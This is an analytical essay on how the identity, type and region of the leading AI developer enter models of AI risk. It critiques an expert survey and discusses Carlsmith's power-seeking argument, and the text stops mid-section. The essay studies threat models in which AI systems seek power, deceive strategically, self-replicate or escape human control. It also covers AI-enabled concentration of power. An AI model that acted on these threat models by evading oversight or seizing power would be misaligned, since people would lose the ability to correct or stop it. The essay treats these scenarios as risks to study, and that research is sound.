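# Who leads AI development, and where: the leading actor and region as variables in models of AI risk

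## What it means for an actor or a region to lead

The leader in AI development is the company, government or other body closest to building transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The follower is the next closest. Some models of AI risk take facts about the leader as inputs, particularly what kind of body it is and where it is based, because the same technology might be more dangerous in some hands than in others. Anyone estimating the danger therefore has to estimate how likely each actor is to build it first. People who argue about this often mean different things by "lead" and "control", and some of their disagreements disappear once they agree on definitions.

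### Transformative AI and models of its risk

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. It also gave a more detailed test, which a system can pass in any of three ways. The system could do all the necessary work of human scientists in developing the technology that drives such a transition. It could do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or over half of all wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. Or it could be an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition itself. This test is less demanding than the one for "high-level machine intelligence", which is AI that can carry out most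 human professions at least as well as a typical person, because a system could pass through its abilities in only a few domains.

The test may not identify a single leader. One actor could be ahead on automated science and another on surveillance, and each would be closest to transformative AI under a different clause of the definition.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI then in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. People who call AI transformative may mean a lasting change in one important domain, as nuclear weapons brought to war, a technology that spreads through the whole economy like electricity, or a break in history like the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone argue that all three involve change that no group could reverse, whatever its will,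 knowledge and resources. This irreversibility explains much of the interest in who develops such AI first. If later developers could undo whatever the first did with its system, it would matter much less who was first.

A risk model breaks a feared outcome into steps or factors that people can estimate, or at least debate, one at a time. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), for example, starts with the probability that someone deploys a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals nobody intended) and the harm to expect if they do. It then traces how armed conflict that does not pit the great powers against each other could increase each term, but it does not quantify the result. A variable does not have to be numerical, as long as it has a set of possible values and an account of what else in the model changes when its value changes.

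For the leader, the same move looks like this:

expected harm = the sum, over all possible leaders, of (probability that this one leads) × (expected harm if it does)

The variable is worth including only if the last factor differs between leaders. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) presents a model with 14 variables, called dimensions, and 47 possible values, called conditions. Actor and region are two of the dimensions, and experts rated the conditions for likelihood and impact. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* lists who will own the most advanced models as an uncertainty, along with what those models will be able to do and how safe they will be. However, Annex C, which scores the scenarios from 1 to 5 on each critical uncertainty, has scales for capability, access, safety, use and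 global cooperation, but not for ownership.

In any model of this form, the expected harm in worlds where a government leads includes the effects of whatever else tends to be true in those worlds. Governments are probably most likely to take over AI development once an arms race is under way, and an arms race would raise the danger under any leader. So government leadership can look dangerous for reasons that have little to do with governments. Isolating the leader's effect requires comparing worlds that differ only in who leads.

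### Identity, actor type, region and lead

"Who leads" combines at least four separate facts. The leader's identity is the specific company, ministry or other actor that is ahead. Its actor type is whether it is a coalition of states, a single government, a company or research institution, or an individual. Its region is the part of the world to which a modeller assigns it, usually based on its headquarters. The lead is how far the leader is ahead of the follower, measured in capability or in months.

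The leader's identity, its actor type, its region and the size of its lead can change separately. If one Californian company overtook another, the leader's identity would change, but its actor type and region would not. If the US government then nationalised the new leader, the actor type would change, but the staff, machines and region would stay the same. A lead can also shrink from a year to a week without any change in the leader's identity, actor type or region.

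A lead can be measured in capability or in time. A gap of fixed size on a capability test equals fewer months when the follower is improving quickly, so a leader can keep its margin in test scores while losing most of its lead in time. The lead in time matters for safety because a developer can spend three months on extra tests and still be first if it is a year ahead, but not if it is a week ahead. Anyone who concludes that companies make riskier leaders than governments should therefore check whether the imagined companies also had smaller leads. Labels like "company" or "Asia-Pacific" also group members that may differ from each other more than the group averages do.

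### How the leader's identity could change the risk

The leader's identity could plausibly affect the level of risk in three ways: through the precautions the leader takes, who commands the finished system, and how rivals and governments respond.

Precautions include how long the leader tests, how much it spends on security and what it lets the system access. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expected harm rises if people become more likely to deploy a misaligned or poorly controllable system, or to give it risky affordances such as access to weapons or critical networks, when humans would struggle to detect and limit the damage. The paper applies this to war, but a careless leader could produce the same effects in peacetime. The follower's precautions also matter if it is close enough behind to deploy a dangerous system of its own.

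Even if the precautions work and an AI system does what its operators want, someone still gives it orders. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) discusses this case under concentrated power, where AI shifts the balance among people and institutions without acting independently. According to the paper, concentration alone does not establish a catastrophe, and wide diffusion raises the problem of whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities. In its account, the outcome depends on accountability, institutional constraints, whether people can contest decisions, and how authority works in practice. Actor type and region might carry some information about these factors, since a ministry answers to different people than a board of directors does, and courts and elections differ from country to country. But they are rough proxies, and someone who already knew a particular leader's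 internal rules would learn little more from its type and region.

The last route is through the leader's effect on what others do and can do. A rival that sees a hostile government in front may speed up, try to steal the technology or threaten force, but the same rival might accept a lead held by a coalition that gives it a say. Location matters because states have trouble enforcing their rules on developers abroad, as a blog post from the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2024) explains, but can enforce them on local deployers, the organisations that put a model to use inside their borders. A leader's home government can regulate the developer directly, while most other governments can regulate only its customers and so have little say over how it trains or tests a model.

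The same leader can lower risk by one route and raise it by another. A secretive state project, for example, might take great care with its system but put very few people in control of it and frighten other governments into starting crash programmes.

### Loss of control and concentration of power

Authors define loss of control in several ways, and the differences matter for questions about the leader. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for scenarios in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) say control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*,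 object that most of this literature never defines control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they conclude that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. One group can therefore be in control of a situation in which another group has lost it.

Chin and colleagues are right about that, so we should keep two terms apart. Loss of control, in the strict sense used here, is a state in which humans, including the developer, can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Concentration of power is a state in which a small group has gained lasting power over others through its command of AI. A population whose government steers its AI perfectly may have lost control of its own future in Chin and colleagues' sense, but not in the strict sense, because somebody could still switch the system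 off.

Uuk and colleagues call a system developer-aligned if it robustly pursues the objectives its developers intend. They note that this is sufficient for control but not necessary, since safety measures might contain an unaligned system. The definition does not require the developers' objectives to be good, so an alignment technique that makes a system obey its developers lowers the risk that everyone loses control but also gives a would-be autocrat a more dependable tool.

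A change of leader can lower the risk of losing control of AI while raising the risk that the leader uses it to seize lasting power. In an invented example, leader A has a 10% chance of losing control of its AI system and, if it keeps control, a 5% chance of using the system to seize lasting power. Leader B is more careful but less accountable, so its chances are 5% and 15%. The chance of one disaster or the other is 14.5% under A (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) and about 19% under B (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15). A is therefore the better leader if the two outcomes are equally bad, but B is better if loss of control is more than about twice as bad. Two people could agree on every probability and still want different leaders, because one thinks human tyranny is nearly as bad as human disempowerment and the other thinks it is much less bad, since a tyranny might one day end.

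The probabilities rest on thin evidence. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 empirical studies of properties that would contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and autonomous replication, and judged the risk "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious validity problems. They state that this is not a probability estimate, and the systems they covered date from mid-2025 or earlier. According to the Singapore Consensus, assessing this risk is much more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, and current capabilities remain insufficient for a loss of control.

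Some losses of control would also not be the work of any single actor. The same document allows for a gradual version, in which AI systems gain economic, cultural and governmental influence bit by bit. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of societal-scale risks from AI, uses a decision tree to sort harms into six types. Five are distinguished by what the technology's creators intended and whether the technology serves that intention. The other type covers harms for which no single institution is primarily responsible, and the leader's identity can explain only a little about these.

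### Hard cases of classification

The Gulf is the obvious test of what it means for a region to lead. Some of the world's biggest technology companies are backing Stargate UAE, a 5-gigawatt data-centre project in Abu Dhabi that will cost more than $30 billion (Cabral, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*, 2026). The UAE's ambassador in Washington said that by May 2026 the first advanced chips had arrived in the country and construction of the campus was under way (Khaleej Times, *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE*, 2026). Gulf sovereign wealth funds also finance AI infrastructure in the United States (UA.News, *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

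If an American company ran its best model in Abu Dhabi, a rule based on headquarters would assign the leader to the United States. A rule based on hardware would assign it to the Middle East, which Kilian and colleagues group with China and Russia in Asia-Pacific. Headquarters is the better guide to precautions, because the managers and engineers who decide on them mostly work there and answer to American law. But the headquarters rule understates how much the hardware's location matters for command of the finished system, since the host state could cut the machines' power or send in soldiers. A modeller who must pick one region should probably use the location of the headquarters and record the host state separately.

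A company under government direction raises the same difficulty for actor type. Kilian and colleagues count a nationalised company as a government and a private one as an institution, with Tencent and Google as their examples. A company that keeps its shareholders while officials decide what it may release and who may use it falls between the two. Ownership is a poor test of such a company's type, and it is more informative to know who can overrule its management, and on which decisions. A firm that set its own safety tests but took orders on military use would act as a company in safety testing and as an arm of government in military use.

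Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A leader that publishes its weights gives away its lead on that model, though it keeps its staff, its hardware and whatever it is training next. It also loses control of the model, since it cannot recall the copies. *Definitions for Conditions*, a sheet of definitions for a survey of this kind, treats distribution as a separate dimension from developer and location, with values that range from open-source availability to confinement in one lab or government programme. This separation seems right, because a world in which the leading company has published its weights is very different from one in which it has not.

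Theft is harder to classify because it can happen without anyone outside noticing. The thief gains the capability, but the public ranking doesn't change, and the leader may keep planning around a lead it no longer has. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, classes leaks and theft as organisational risks, separate from the risk of rogue AI. That fits the cause, which lies in the leader's precautions, but the effect is mostly on who controls the system.

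A developer can also lead while keeping its best model private, because leading is defined by closeness to transformative AI. Outsiders can rank only what they can see, and rivals and governments respond to the developer they believe is ahead. When the real and apparent leaders differ, the first two routes depend on the real leader and the third depends largely on the apparent one. If rivals also hold models back, the leader may not know it is ahead, and could skimp on testing to beat a competitor that is a year behind.

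## The expert survey that rated leaders and regions

A model that treats the leader as a variable needs a number for each possible leader. One way to get these numbers is to ask experts, as Kilian and colleagues did in 2022. They posted the first version of their paper on 6 November, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the journal *Futures* published it in August 2023. All three worked at National Intelligence University, which serves the US intelligence agencies, though they state that the views are their own.

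### How morphological analysis works

Their method, general morphological analysis, suits problems with many uncertain parts that are hard to measure. An analyst lists the dimensions of the problem and the possible conditions within each, then treats every combination of one condition per dimension as a possible future. The number of futures grows quickly, from 16 with two dimensions of four conditions each to 256 with four such dimensions. The analyst then checks the conditions in pairs (cross-consistency assessment), discards any future containing two conditions that could not be true together, and studies the rest.

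Usually a small group of specialists does all of this in one room. Kilian and colleagues thought that advanced AI was too contested and too interdisciplinary for that, so they sent out a survey and used software to combine the answers. They worked in five steps:

1. They averaged the respondents' ratings of each condition and arrayed the conditions along both axes of a matrix, so that each cell stood for a pair.
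2. They removed inconsistent and duplicate pairs, and gave each remaining pair the average of its two conditions' scores.
3. They treated the conditions as a network, with links between conditions whose ratings correlated, and searched it for groups.
4. They sorted the pairs into four clusters with k-means, an algorithm that puts points with similar values together in however many groups the user chooses.
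5. They wrote a scenario around each cluster.

The 14 dimensions fall into three classes. Technological transition covers the capability of the AI, how widely it spreads, how fast it takes off, what accelerates it, which technical paradigm produces it and when it arrives. Socio-technical ecology covers race dynamics, the dominant type of risk and the main technical safety problem. The third class is control, which the survey form, *AI Alternative Futures*, labels "Governance-Control". It includes "developer entity" and "developer location", along with safety techniques, international governance and corporate governance. Kilian and colleagues describe these as the areas that policy can change most directly. Whether the leader's location belongs among them is debatable, because a government can write a safety standard but can only influence which region leads, and other governments will push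 back.

The paper reports 47 conditions, but its table of scores and the survey form each list 46. The paper's total of 15,116,544 possible futures also implies 46, because it equals 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, the number of combinations for four dimensions with four conditions each and ten with three.

### The definitions and the scores

Respondents judged how likely each condition was and what impact it would have on society and security. *Definitions for Conditions* explained the labels to them. Coalitions include international organisations and military alliances, such as the EU and NATO. A country can take the lead through a national programme, through its military or by nationalising companies. Institutions include private companies, non-profits and academic bodies. An individual is a private developer, and *Definitions for Conditions* describes this case as more likely if research stays open-source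 and needs few resources.

"USA-Western European" covers the United States, the EU and close allies that people often consider Western, such as Japan and Australia. "Asia-Pacific" covers the rest of Asia, the Pacific islands, Russia and the Middle East. Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean make up the third region, labeled "other" in the table of scores.

| Dimension | Condition | Impact | Likelihood |
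|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Coalition | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Actor | Country | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| Actor | Institution | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Actor | Individual | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Region | US-EU | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Region | Asia-Pacific | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Region | Other | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Respondents considered a Western institution the most likely leader, which combines the actor type they rated most harmful with the region they rated least harmful. They also treated the leader as a major influence on the outcome. Their impact ratings for a coalition and an institution differed by 0.62, close to the difference between a slow and a fast takeoff (0.68) and larger than the difference between the latest and earliest arrival dates (0.44). Ratings for the two main regions differed by 0.46.

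A low impact score seems to mean a good effect rather than a small one. International cooperation on AI would presumably change a great deal, yet it scored 0.13. The form's answer options support this reading, since they run from a great increase through "no effect" to a great decrease. If those options map evenly onto the scale from 0 to 1, 0.5 means no effect. In that case, respondents thought a Western lead would make the world considerably safer, a lead in Africa or Latin America would make little difference, and an Asia-Pacific lead would make the world somewhat more dangerous. They were therefore less pessimistic about an Asia-Pacific lead than the gap of 0.46 alone suggests.

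The low score for a country, 0.39, is harder to explain. It is about half the score for institutions, yet respondents gave an AI arms race an impact of 0.86, and the definition of that race includes governments taking control of research and using top companies as an arm of military power. Someone who expects governments to take the lead mainly in that way should rate government leadership as dangerous too. Perhaps respondents imagined a peaceful public programme, in which case the score covers only the best outcome. Or they may have followed the instruction to judge each condition independently and so set the arms race aside. The score would then come closer to measuring what a government leader would itself contribute to the danger.

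### From ratings to four scenarios

Kilian and colleagues scored a pair of conditions by averaging the two impacts and, separately, the two likelihoods. Their example pairs human-level AI (impact 0.74, likelihood 0.51) with a competitive takeoff of moderate speed (impact 0.50, likelihood 0.55), which gives an impact of about 0.6 and a likelihood of 0.53.

The consistency check seems to have removed very little. The paper reports 1,120 pairs after the check, but the 46 conditions in the table form only 981 distinct pairs across different dimensions. Three more conditions, about how superintelligence might emerge, appear in the paper's appendix and network but not in its table of scores. Adding them brings the count to 1,119, one short of the reported total. This suggests, but does not prove, that the check eliminated only pairs within a single dimension and kept every other combination, including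 odd ones such as an individual developer winning a government-led arms race.

*Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a morphological analysis of possible futures for human technology, used a more demanding check. Its authors rated the consistency of each pair of conditions from 0 (none) to 3 (high) and rejected every pair below 2. They used a language model to generate arguments but made the final judgments themselves. Such ratings reflect how well two conditions fit together, which an average of two separately chosen scores cannot do.

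The network search divided the conditions into two communities. The first contains institution, individual, Asia-Pacific and "other", along with arms race, fast takeoff, weak international governance, declining corporate safety standards and arrival within 20 years. The second contains coalition, country and US-EU, along with cooperation, strong international governance and arrival after more than 40 years.

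The arms-race and cooperation communities mostly separate the conditions respondents thought bad from those they thought good. Every scored condition in the arms-race community has an impact of at least 0.53, while nearly every one in the cooperation community is below 0.5. (Multipolar diffusion, in which leading companies in several countries reach rough parity, is an exception at 0.56.) The division therefore doesn't show that a corporate or Asian lead goes together with an arms race, since two conditions can both be bad without either making the other more likely.

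The four scenarios came from the k-means clusters, not from these communities:

- In Balancing Act, countries turn inward, progress slows and a few innovators in the United States or EU find a new path to advanced AI, which arrives after about 2062.
- In Accelerating Change, Western technology giants gain power at the expense of states, and advanced AI arrives between about 2042 and 2062.
- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, general intelligence emerges from many interacting AI systems, again in the West and over the same period.
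- In Emergence, a non-Western state leads during an arms race, takeoff is fast and advanced AI arrives before 2042.

Kilian and colleagues rate Emergence as the least likely and most harmful of their four scenarios, and it is the only one with a non-Western leader. Their procedure made it likely that the most harmful scenario would have such a leader. They describe the clustering as separating the values from lowest to highest, and they then matched conditions to the four groups. Asia-Pacific has the highest impact score of any region, so grouping high scores together tends to place it with fast takeoff and arms race. No scenario has an American company or agency winning an arms race through a fast takeoff, though the ratings don't rule that out.

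The actor variable is also unclear in Emergence. The scenario's advanced systems are in large companies or secret government programmes, and the state nationalises some of the companies. The paper's definition counts a nationalised company as a country, the second-safest actor type in the survey. A reader of the scenario could easily conclude that state control is part of the danger, while the survey scores suggest the opposite.

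### Why averaging cannot combine an actor with a region

The pair scores seem to offer what someone comparing leaders would want, a rating for each kind of actor in each region. For an actor with impact A in a region with impact R, the pair's impact is (A + R) / 2, which gives these values:

| Impact of the pair | US-EU | Asia-Pacific | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 0.175 | 0.405 | 0.340 |
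| Country | 0.295 | 0.525 | 0.460 |
| Institution | 0.485 | 0.715 | 0.650 |
| Individual | 0.380 | 0.610 | 0.545 |

Changing the region from the West to Asia-Pacific raises the impact from 0.485 to 0.715 for an institution and from 0.295 to 0.525 for a country. The increase is 0.23 for both, as it is for a coalition or an individual, because A cancels out and leaves (0.66 − 0.20) / 2. Similarly, replacing a country with an institution adds 0.19 in every region.

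The method therefore cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of the region depends on the actor. Such interactions seem likely. The difference between an elected government and an unelected one probably matters more when the government commands the AI than when a university does. It may also matter more for a company that officials can direct than for one that can challenge them in court. A coalition that included both the United States and China would not fit into a single region, yet the method would score it as Western or Asian. Kilian and colleagues would have had to ask respondents about combinations of actor and region to learn whether region matters equally for every actor.

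Averaging works even less well for likelihoods. It gives a Western institution a likelihood of (0.70 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.74, higher than the 0.70 for an institution anywhere, which is impossible because every Western institution is an institution. If actor and region were independent, the correct calculation would be 0.70 × 0.78, or about 0.55. The error is larger for unlikely pairs. An individual in Africa or Latin America gets 0.29 by averaging but about 0.08 by multiplying.

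### Likelihoods that add up to more than one

Only one actor can be first and only one region can host it, so the probabilities within each dimension should add up to about 1. The likelihoods add up to 1.99 for actors and 1.59 for regions. Kilian and colleagues told respondents to judge each condition independently, using five verbal options from highly unlikely (0–10%) to highly likely (91–100%), so the answers did not have to add up to 1.

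The wording of the actor entries also encouraged high totals. The form asked respondents to rate whether governments "develop advanced AI" and whether corporations or organisations do, and both can happen. Only the entry for an individual mentions creating the first such system. The separate definitions are inconsistent too, since those for coalitions and institutions include the word "first" but the one for countries does not. The 0.60 for a country may therefore partly reflect a belief that some government will eventually have advanced AI, which is weak evidence about who leads. The definitions of the West and Asia-Pacific do refer to the first system, yet the likelihoods of those two regions alone add up to 1.32, so loose wording cannot fully explain the high totals.

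Dividing each likelihood by its dimension's total gives rough shares. An institution gets 35%, a country 30%, a coalition 19% and an individual 16%, while the West gets 49%, Asia-Pacific 34% and the rest 17%. If the impact scores are consistent, weighting each by its share should give the same overall expected impact for actors as for regions, since both sets cover all the possible leaders. The result is 0.50 for actors and 0.41 for regions. The most likely explanation is that respondents compared the conditions within each dimension, as the form's ranking instructions encouraged, instead of using one fixed scale of harm throughout. If so, comparisons among actors or among regions are more reliable than comparisons between the two sets.

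### Who answered, and what they took the labels to mean

Kilian and colleagues received 79 responses to their questions on likelihood but only 42 to those on impact, whose scores matter most for comparing leaders. They attribute the difference to the speculation and value judgments that the impact questions required, which made many technical experts uncomfortable.

Even so, a sample of 42 is large enough to detect the main regional gap. If we assume that individual impact ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25, the 95% margin of error around each average would be about ±0.08. The gap of 0.46 between Asia-Pacific and the West is far larger than that, but the gap of 0.13 between Asia-Pacific and "other" is much less certain.

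The way respondents were selected is a bigger problem than sampling error. Kilian and colleagues approached university groups that study AI risk, AI companies with safety teams, existential-risk organisations, machine-learning researchers, and analysts of emerging technology, including some in defence and intelligence. They also recruited through AI alignment forums and existential-risk conferences. They name DeepMind and OpenAI among the respondents' organisations but no Chinese company or institute, and they describe respondents by expertise, not nationality. People who work on American security, or with those who do, may have good reasons to fear a Chinese lead, but they may also rate a rival more harshly than neutral judges would. A larger sample from the same groups would reduce the margin of error but not any such bias.

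Respondents also varied in expertise, classing themselves as having basic, intermediate or expert knowledge. Kilian and colleagues write that those with basic knowledge rated conditions "somewhat haphazardly", with large swings between questions. The more experienced respondents stayed closer to the average. But rating regions takes knowledge of politics as well as AI, and Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that an alignment researcher does not necessarily know much about governance.

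Respondents probably understood the regional labels differently. The survey's definition of Asia-Pacific includes China, Russia, India and Israel but leaves out Japan and Australia. South Korea and Taiwan could go in either region, since they are in East Asia but have close ties to the United States. The form showed only the short names and a link to the definitions, so a respondent who did not follow the link could reasonably have counted Japan as Asia-Pacific. Respondents who did follow it were rating a group defined largely by its distance from the American alliance system.

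So the 0.66 probably reflects mostly respondents' views of China, diluted by their views of the region's other members. It is not an estimate of what would happen if a typical Asian developer led. A modeller interested in China should ask about it directly. The same applies to authoritarian government, since India and Russia share a region here but have very different political systems.

The impact question was worded inconsistently, which could have distorted every score. One instruction was to rank conditions from most to least dangerous, another described the scale as running from "greatly increase to greatly decrease security", and the column heading referred to impact on society, technical safety and security. A respondent who thought a Chinese lead very dangerous might choose "greatly increase", meaning more danger, or "greatly decrease", meaning less security. Most respondents seem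 to have used the scale in the same direction, since cooperation and an arms race were near opposite ends when conditions were ranked by average score. But anyone who reversed the scale would have pulled the averages towards the middle, so the real differences in opinion could be larger than the published ones.

### The correlation between developer and race dynamics

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.993 between "developer", its other name for the actor dimension, and race dynamics. Taken at face value, a correlation that close to 1 means that who develops AI and how hard countries and companies race are almost the same variable.

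The correlation cannot show which developer goes with which kind of race, because Kilian and colleagues compared whole dimensions by averaging the scores of all the conditions in each. The average impact for developer is (0.15 + 0.39 + 0.77 + 0.56) / 4, or about 0.47, which does not describe any particular developer. If every respondent had swapped their ratings for coalition and institution, so that coalitions looked dangerous and companies looked safe, each average and the correlation would be unchanged.

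Near-perfect correlations were also common. Timeline and developer have the same correlation of 0.993, race dynamics and safety technique have 0.991, and dominant risk and technical risk have 0.994. Much of this may be because some people rate almost everything high and others rate almost everything low, which makes averages rise and fall together across unrelated questions. The correlations are also only between opinions. Showing that a certain kind of leader intensifies a race would require evidence about how rivals respond to leaders, or at least expert judgments about that response.

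### The defence that the exercise explores and does not predict

Kilian and colleagues anticipate some of this criticism. They cite the poor record of past AI predictions and the biases of expert judgment, and they say they do not aim to predict any particular path. Some participants complained that several dimensions depended on each other and that the conditions were not all mutually exclusive. The researchers replied that respondents should rate each condition on its own, because the analysis would deal with the connections separately. They also wrote on the form that the ratings served only to create a continuum of risk and likelihood.

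This is a fair defence of the scenarios. A scenario can be useful without being probable, and planners who have only imagined a Western lead may learn something from Emergence. The defence also excuses the likelihoods that exceed 1, provided nobody treats them as probabilities, but Kilian and colleagues do so in places. They describe components of Emergence, including leadership by powers in East or South Asia, as having scored "at or below 50 percent probability", although their table gives Asia-Pacific 0.54. They also promised to deal with the connections later, but averaging could not do that.

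The survey still provides modest evidence about opinion. In 2022, a self-selected group with an interest in AI risk thought that a leading company would be more harmful than a leading government, and that a leader outside the Western alliance would be more harmful than one inside it. This evidence doesn't support treating 0.66 or 0.77 as a measured level of danger. The respondents also offered opinions, not data, on whether developers in the two regions actually behave differently.

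### Later surveys of experts and voters

Later surveys improve on this design, but two of the larger ones used different questions. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) compared 120 AI experts with 400 registered US voters in October 2023. Kilian was a co-author. The experts had all published at one of the top three machine-learning conferences in the previous three years, so belonging to an alignment forum no longer qualified someone to take part. Selection remained a concern because only about 1.5% of the 8,000 researchers emailed took part.

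Participants rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks on sliders from 0 to 100. One risk was closely related to who leads AI development. Participants first estimated the chance that one or more countries would gain a strategic advantage in AI that favours authoritarianism, for example because authoritarian governments built radically advanced AI before others. This wording specifies authoritarianism, the feature of a leader that people worry about, which the label "Asia-Pacific" does not. But the matching impact question was about "losing an AI race". The two answers may concern different events, because a country can lose a race to a democratic ally, and authoritarian governments can gain an advantage without anyone winning a race.

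Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that majorities of both experts and voters wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations and non-governmental organisations to manage most AI risk. About 15% of experts and 26% of voters chose the companies. This resembles the earlier ranking, in which coalitions looked safest and institutions most harmful, but someone could want a treaty body to manage the risk and still prefer that an American company build the technology.

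The other survey is a Delphi study, a method in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. To rate severity, each expert divided 100 points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The points represent probabilities that add up to 1, so experts could express uncertainty instead of choosing a single level.

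Saeri and colleagues used seven actor types: general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users, and people affected by AI. Experts rated each actor's vulnerability to a risk and its responsibility for addressing that risk. General-purpose developers and governance actors, such as governments and regulators, received the highest responsibility ratings, typically 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings don't show who would be the safest leader. An expert might consider companies highly responsible because they are careless or because they are the ones who can fix the problem. The study also includes governments only as regulators, not as possible builders of transformative AI, and has no regional variable.

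Two of the study's 24 risks bear on what a leader could change. Under business as usual, experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 and power centralisation an 18.0% chance. Catastrophic harm means, for instance, over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If governments and organisations took pragmatic precautions, the figures fell to about 7% and 11%. The experts apparently thought these precautions would reduce the risk from racing more than the risk from concentrated power. If they are right, who controls the finished system will still matter even when developers have slowed down enough to test it. However, the 95% intervals for the two business-as-usual figures overlap heavily. The panel was also 79% European or North American by region, and a wider one might see concentrated power differently.

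A repeat of the 2022 survey could borrow from these methods. Experts would divide 100 points among possible first developers, then rate the harm from particular combinations of actor and region, such as a Chinese company or a European public laboratory, with the size of the lead held fixed. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which concerns how much language models would help attackers, describes a suitable procedure. Experts make individual estimates, discuss them as a group and estimate again, each giving a best guess with a confidence interval. The intervals would show how confident experts are when they rate one leader as more dangerous than another.

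Asking experts about every combination of leading actor and region would be expensive. Four actor types and three regions make 12 combinations, and asking about both a short lead and a long one would double that. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) worried that expert elicitation is expensive, that experts are scarce, and that few of them understand both AI development and the domains where the harm would occur. Some wanted to find out whether AI systems could stand in for human experts, while others objected that this has little empirical support. The shortage is probably worse than usual for the question of who leads, since a useful respondent would have to know both how a laboratory tests its models and how a foreign ministry would treat the leading laboratory.

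## Leadership in other risk models, scenarios and war games

Kilian and colleagues made the leader an explicit variable and asked experts to score it. Several of the best-known models of AI risk have no such variable, although many of their probabilities would depend on who develops the AI. Scenario writers name a leader more often, but they tend to keep the same one throughout, so readers rarely see how the same events would unfold under another.

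### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He considered systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or military strategy, and that plan with a realistic understanding of how power would help them. He split the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. He did not ask who would lead, so the last column of this table extends his argument.

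| Premise | Estimate | What a different leader could change |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | How much money and effort goes into building them |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Whether the leader wants autonomous agents or narrower tools |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | The quality of its safety research, and what it finds attractive |
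| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | How long it tests and how much risk it accepts |
| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | Whether it notices failures early and helps others correct them |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Very little |

Multiplying the six estimates gives about 5%. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He treated all the numbers as tentative, and in May 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%.

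Carlsmith describes the decision to deploy a system in the same way whether the decision-makers work for a laboratory, a company or a government. They consider how likely the system is to be safe and what they would gain by deploying it, including profit, power, prestige and keeping up with a competitor. A modeller could represent actor type by changing the weight on each factor. For example, a ministry might care less about profit than a company does and more about a foreign rival. If a change of leader lowered the fourth premise from 65% to 45%, Carlsmith's overall estimate would fall from 5.1% to 3.6%.

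However, the fourth premise covers every deployed system, whoever built it. Carlsmith argues that as more actors become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is overconfident or willing to gamble. If actors behave independently, and actor *i* has a probability *pᵢ* of causing a disaster, then:

P(at least one disaster) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose the leader has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and each of four followers has an independent 20% chance. The chance of at least one disaster is 63%, and making the leader perfectly safe only reduces it to 59%. With one follower instead of four, the same improvement reduces the chance from 28% to 20%. So the leader's own precautions matter most when few others can build the system, unless the leader can also influence what the others do.

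Carlsmith also points out that developers who skimp on safety may pull ahead, because they can put more resources into making their systems more capable. So even if leading companies took more risks than governments, a typical company might not, because the race may have selected the most reckless ones. But he also notes that responsible actors often have more talent and money, and that drug companies compete to be first without a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market pressure.

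His total leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. Replacing an accountable leader with a would-be dictator would therefore change his estimate only if the dictator took different precautions.

### Where a leader would enter a fault tree

A fault tree starts from a disaster and works backwards through the events that could combine to cause it. An AND gate means that the event above it requires all the events below, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew such a tree for an AI that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. In their tree, catastrophe requires six conditions at once:

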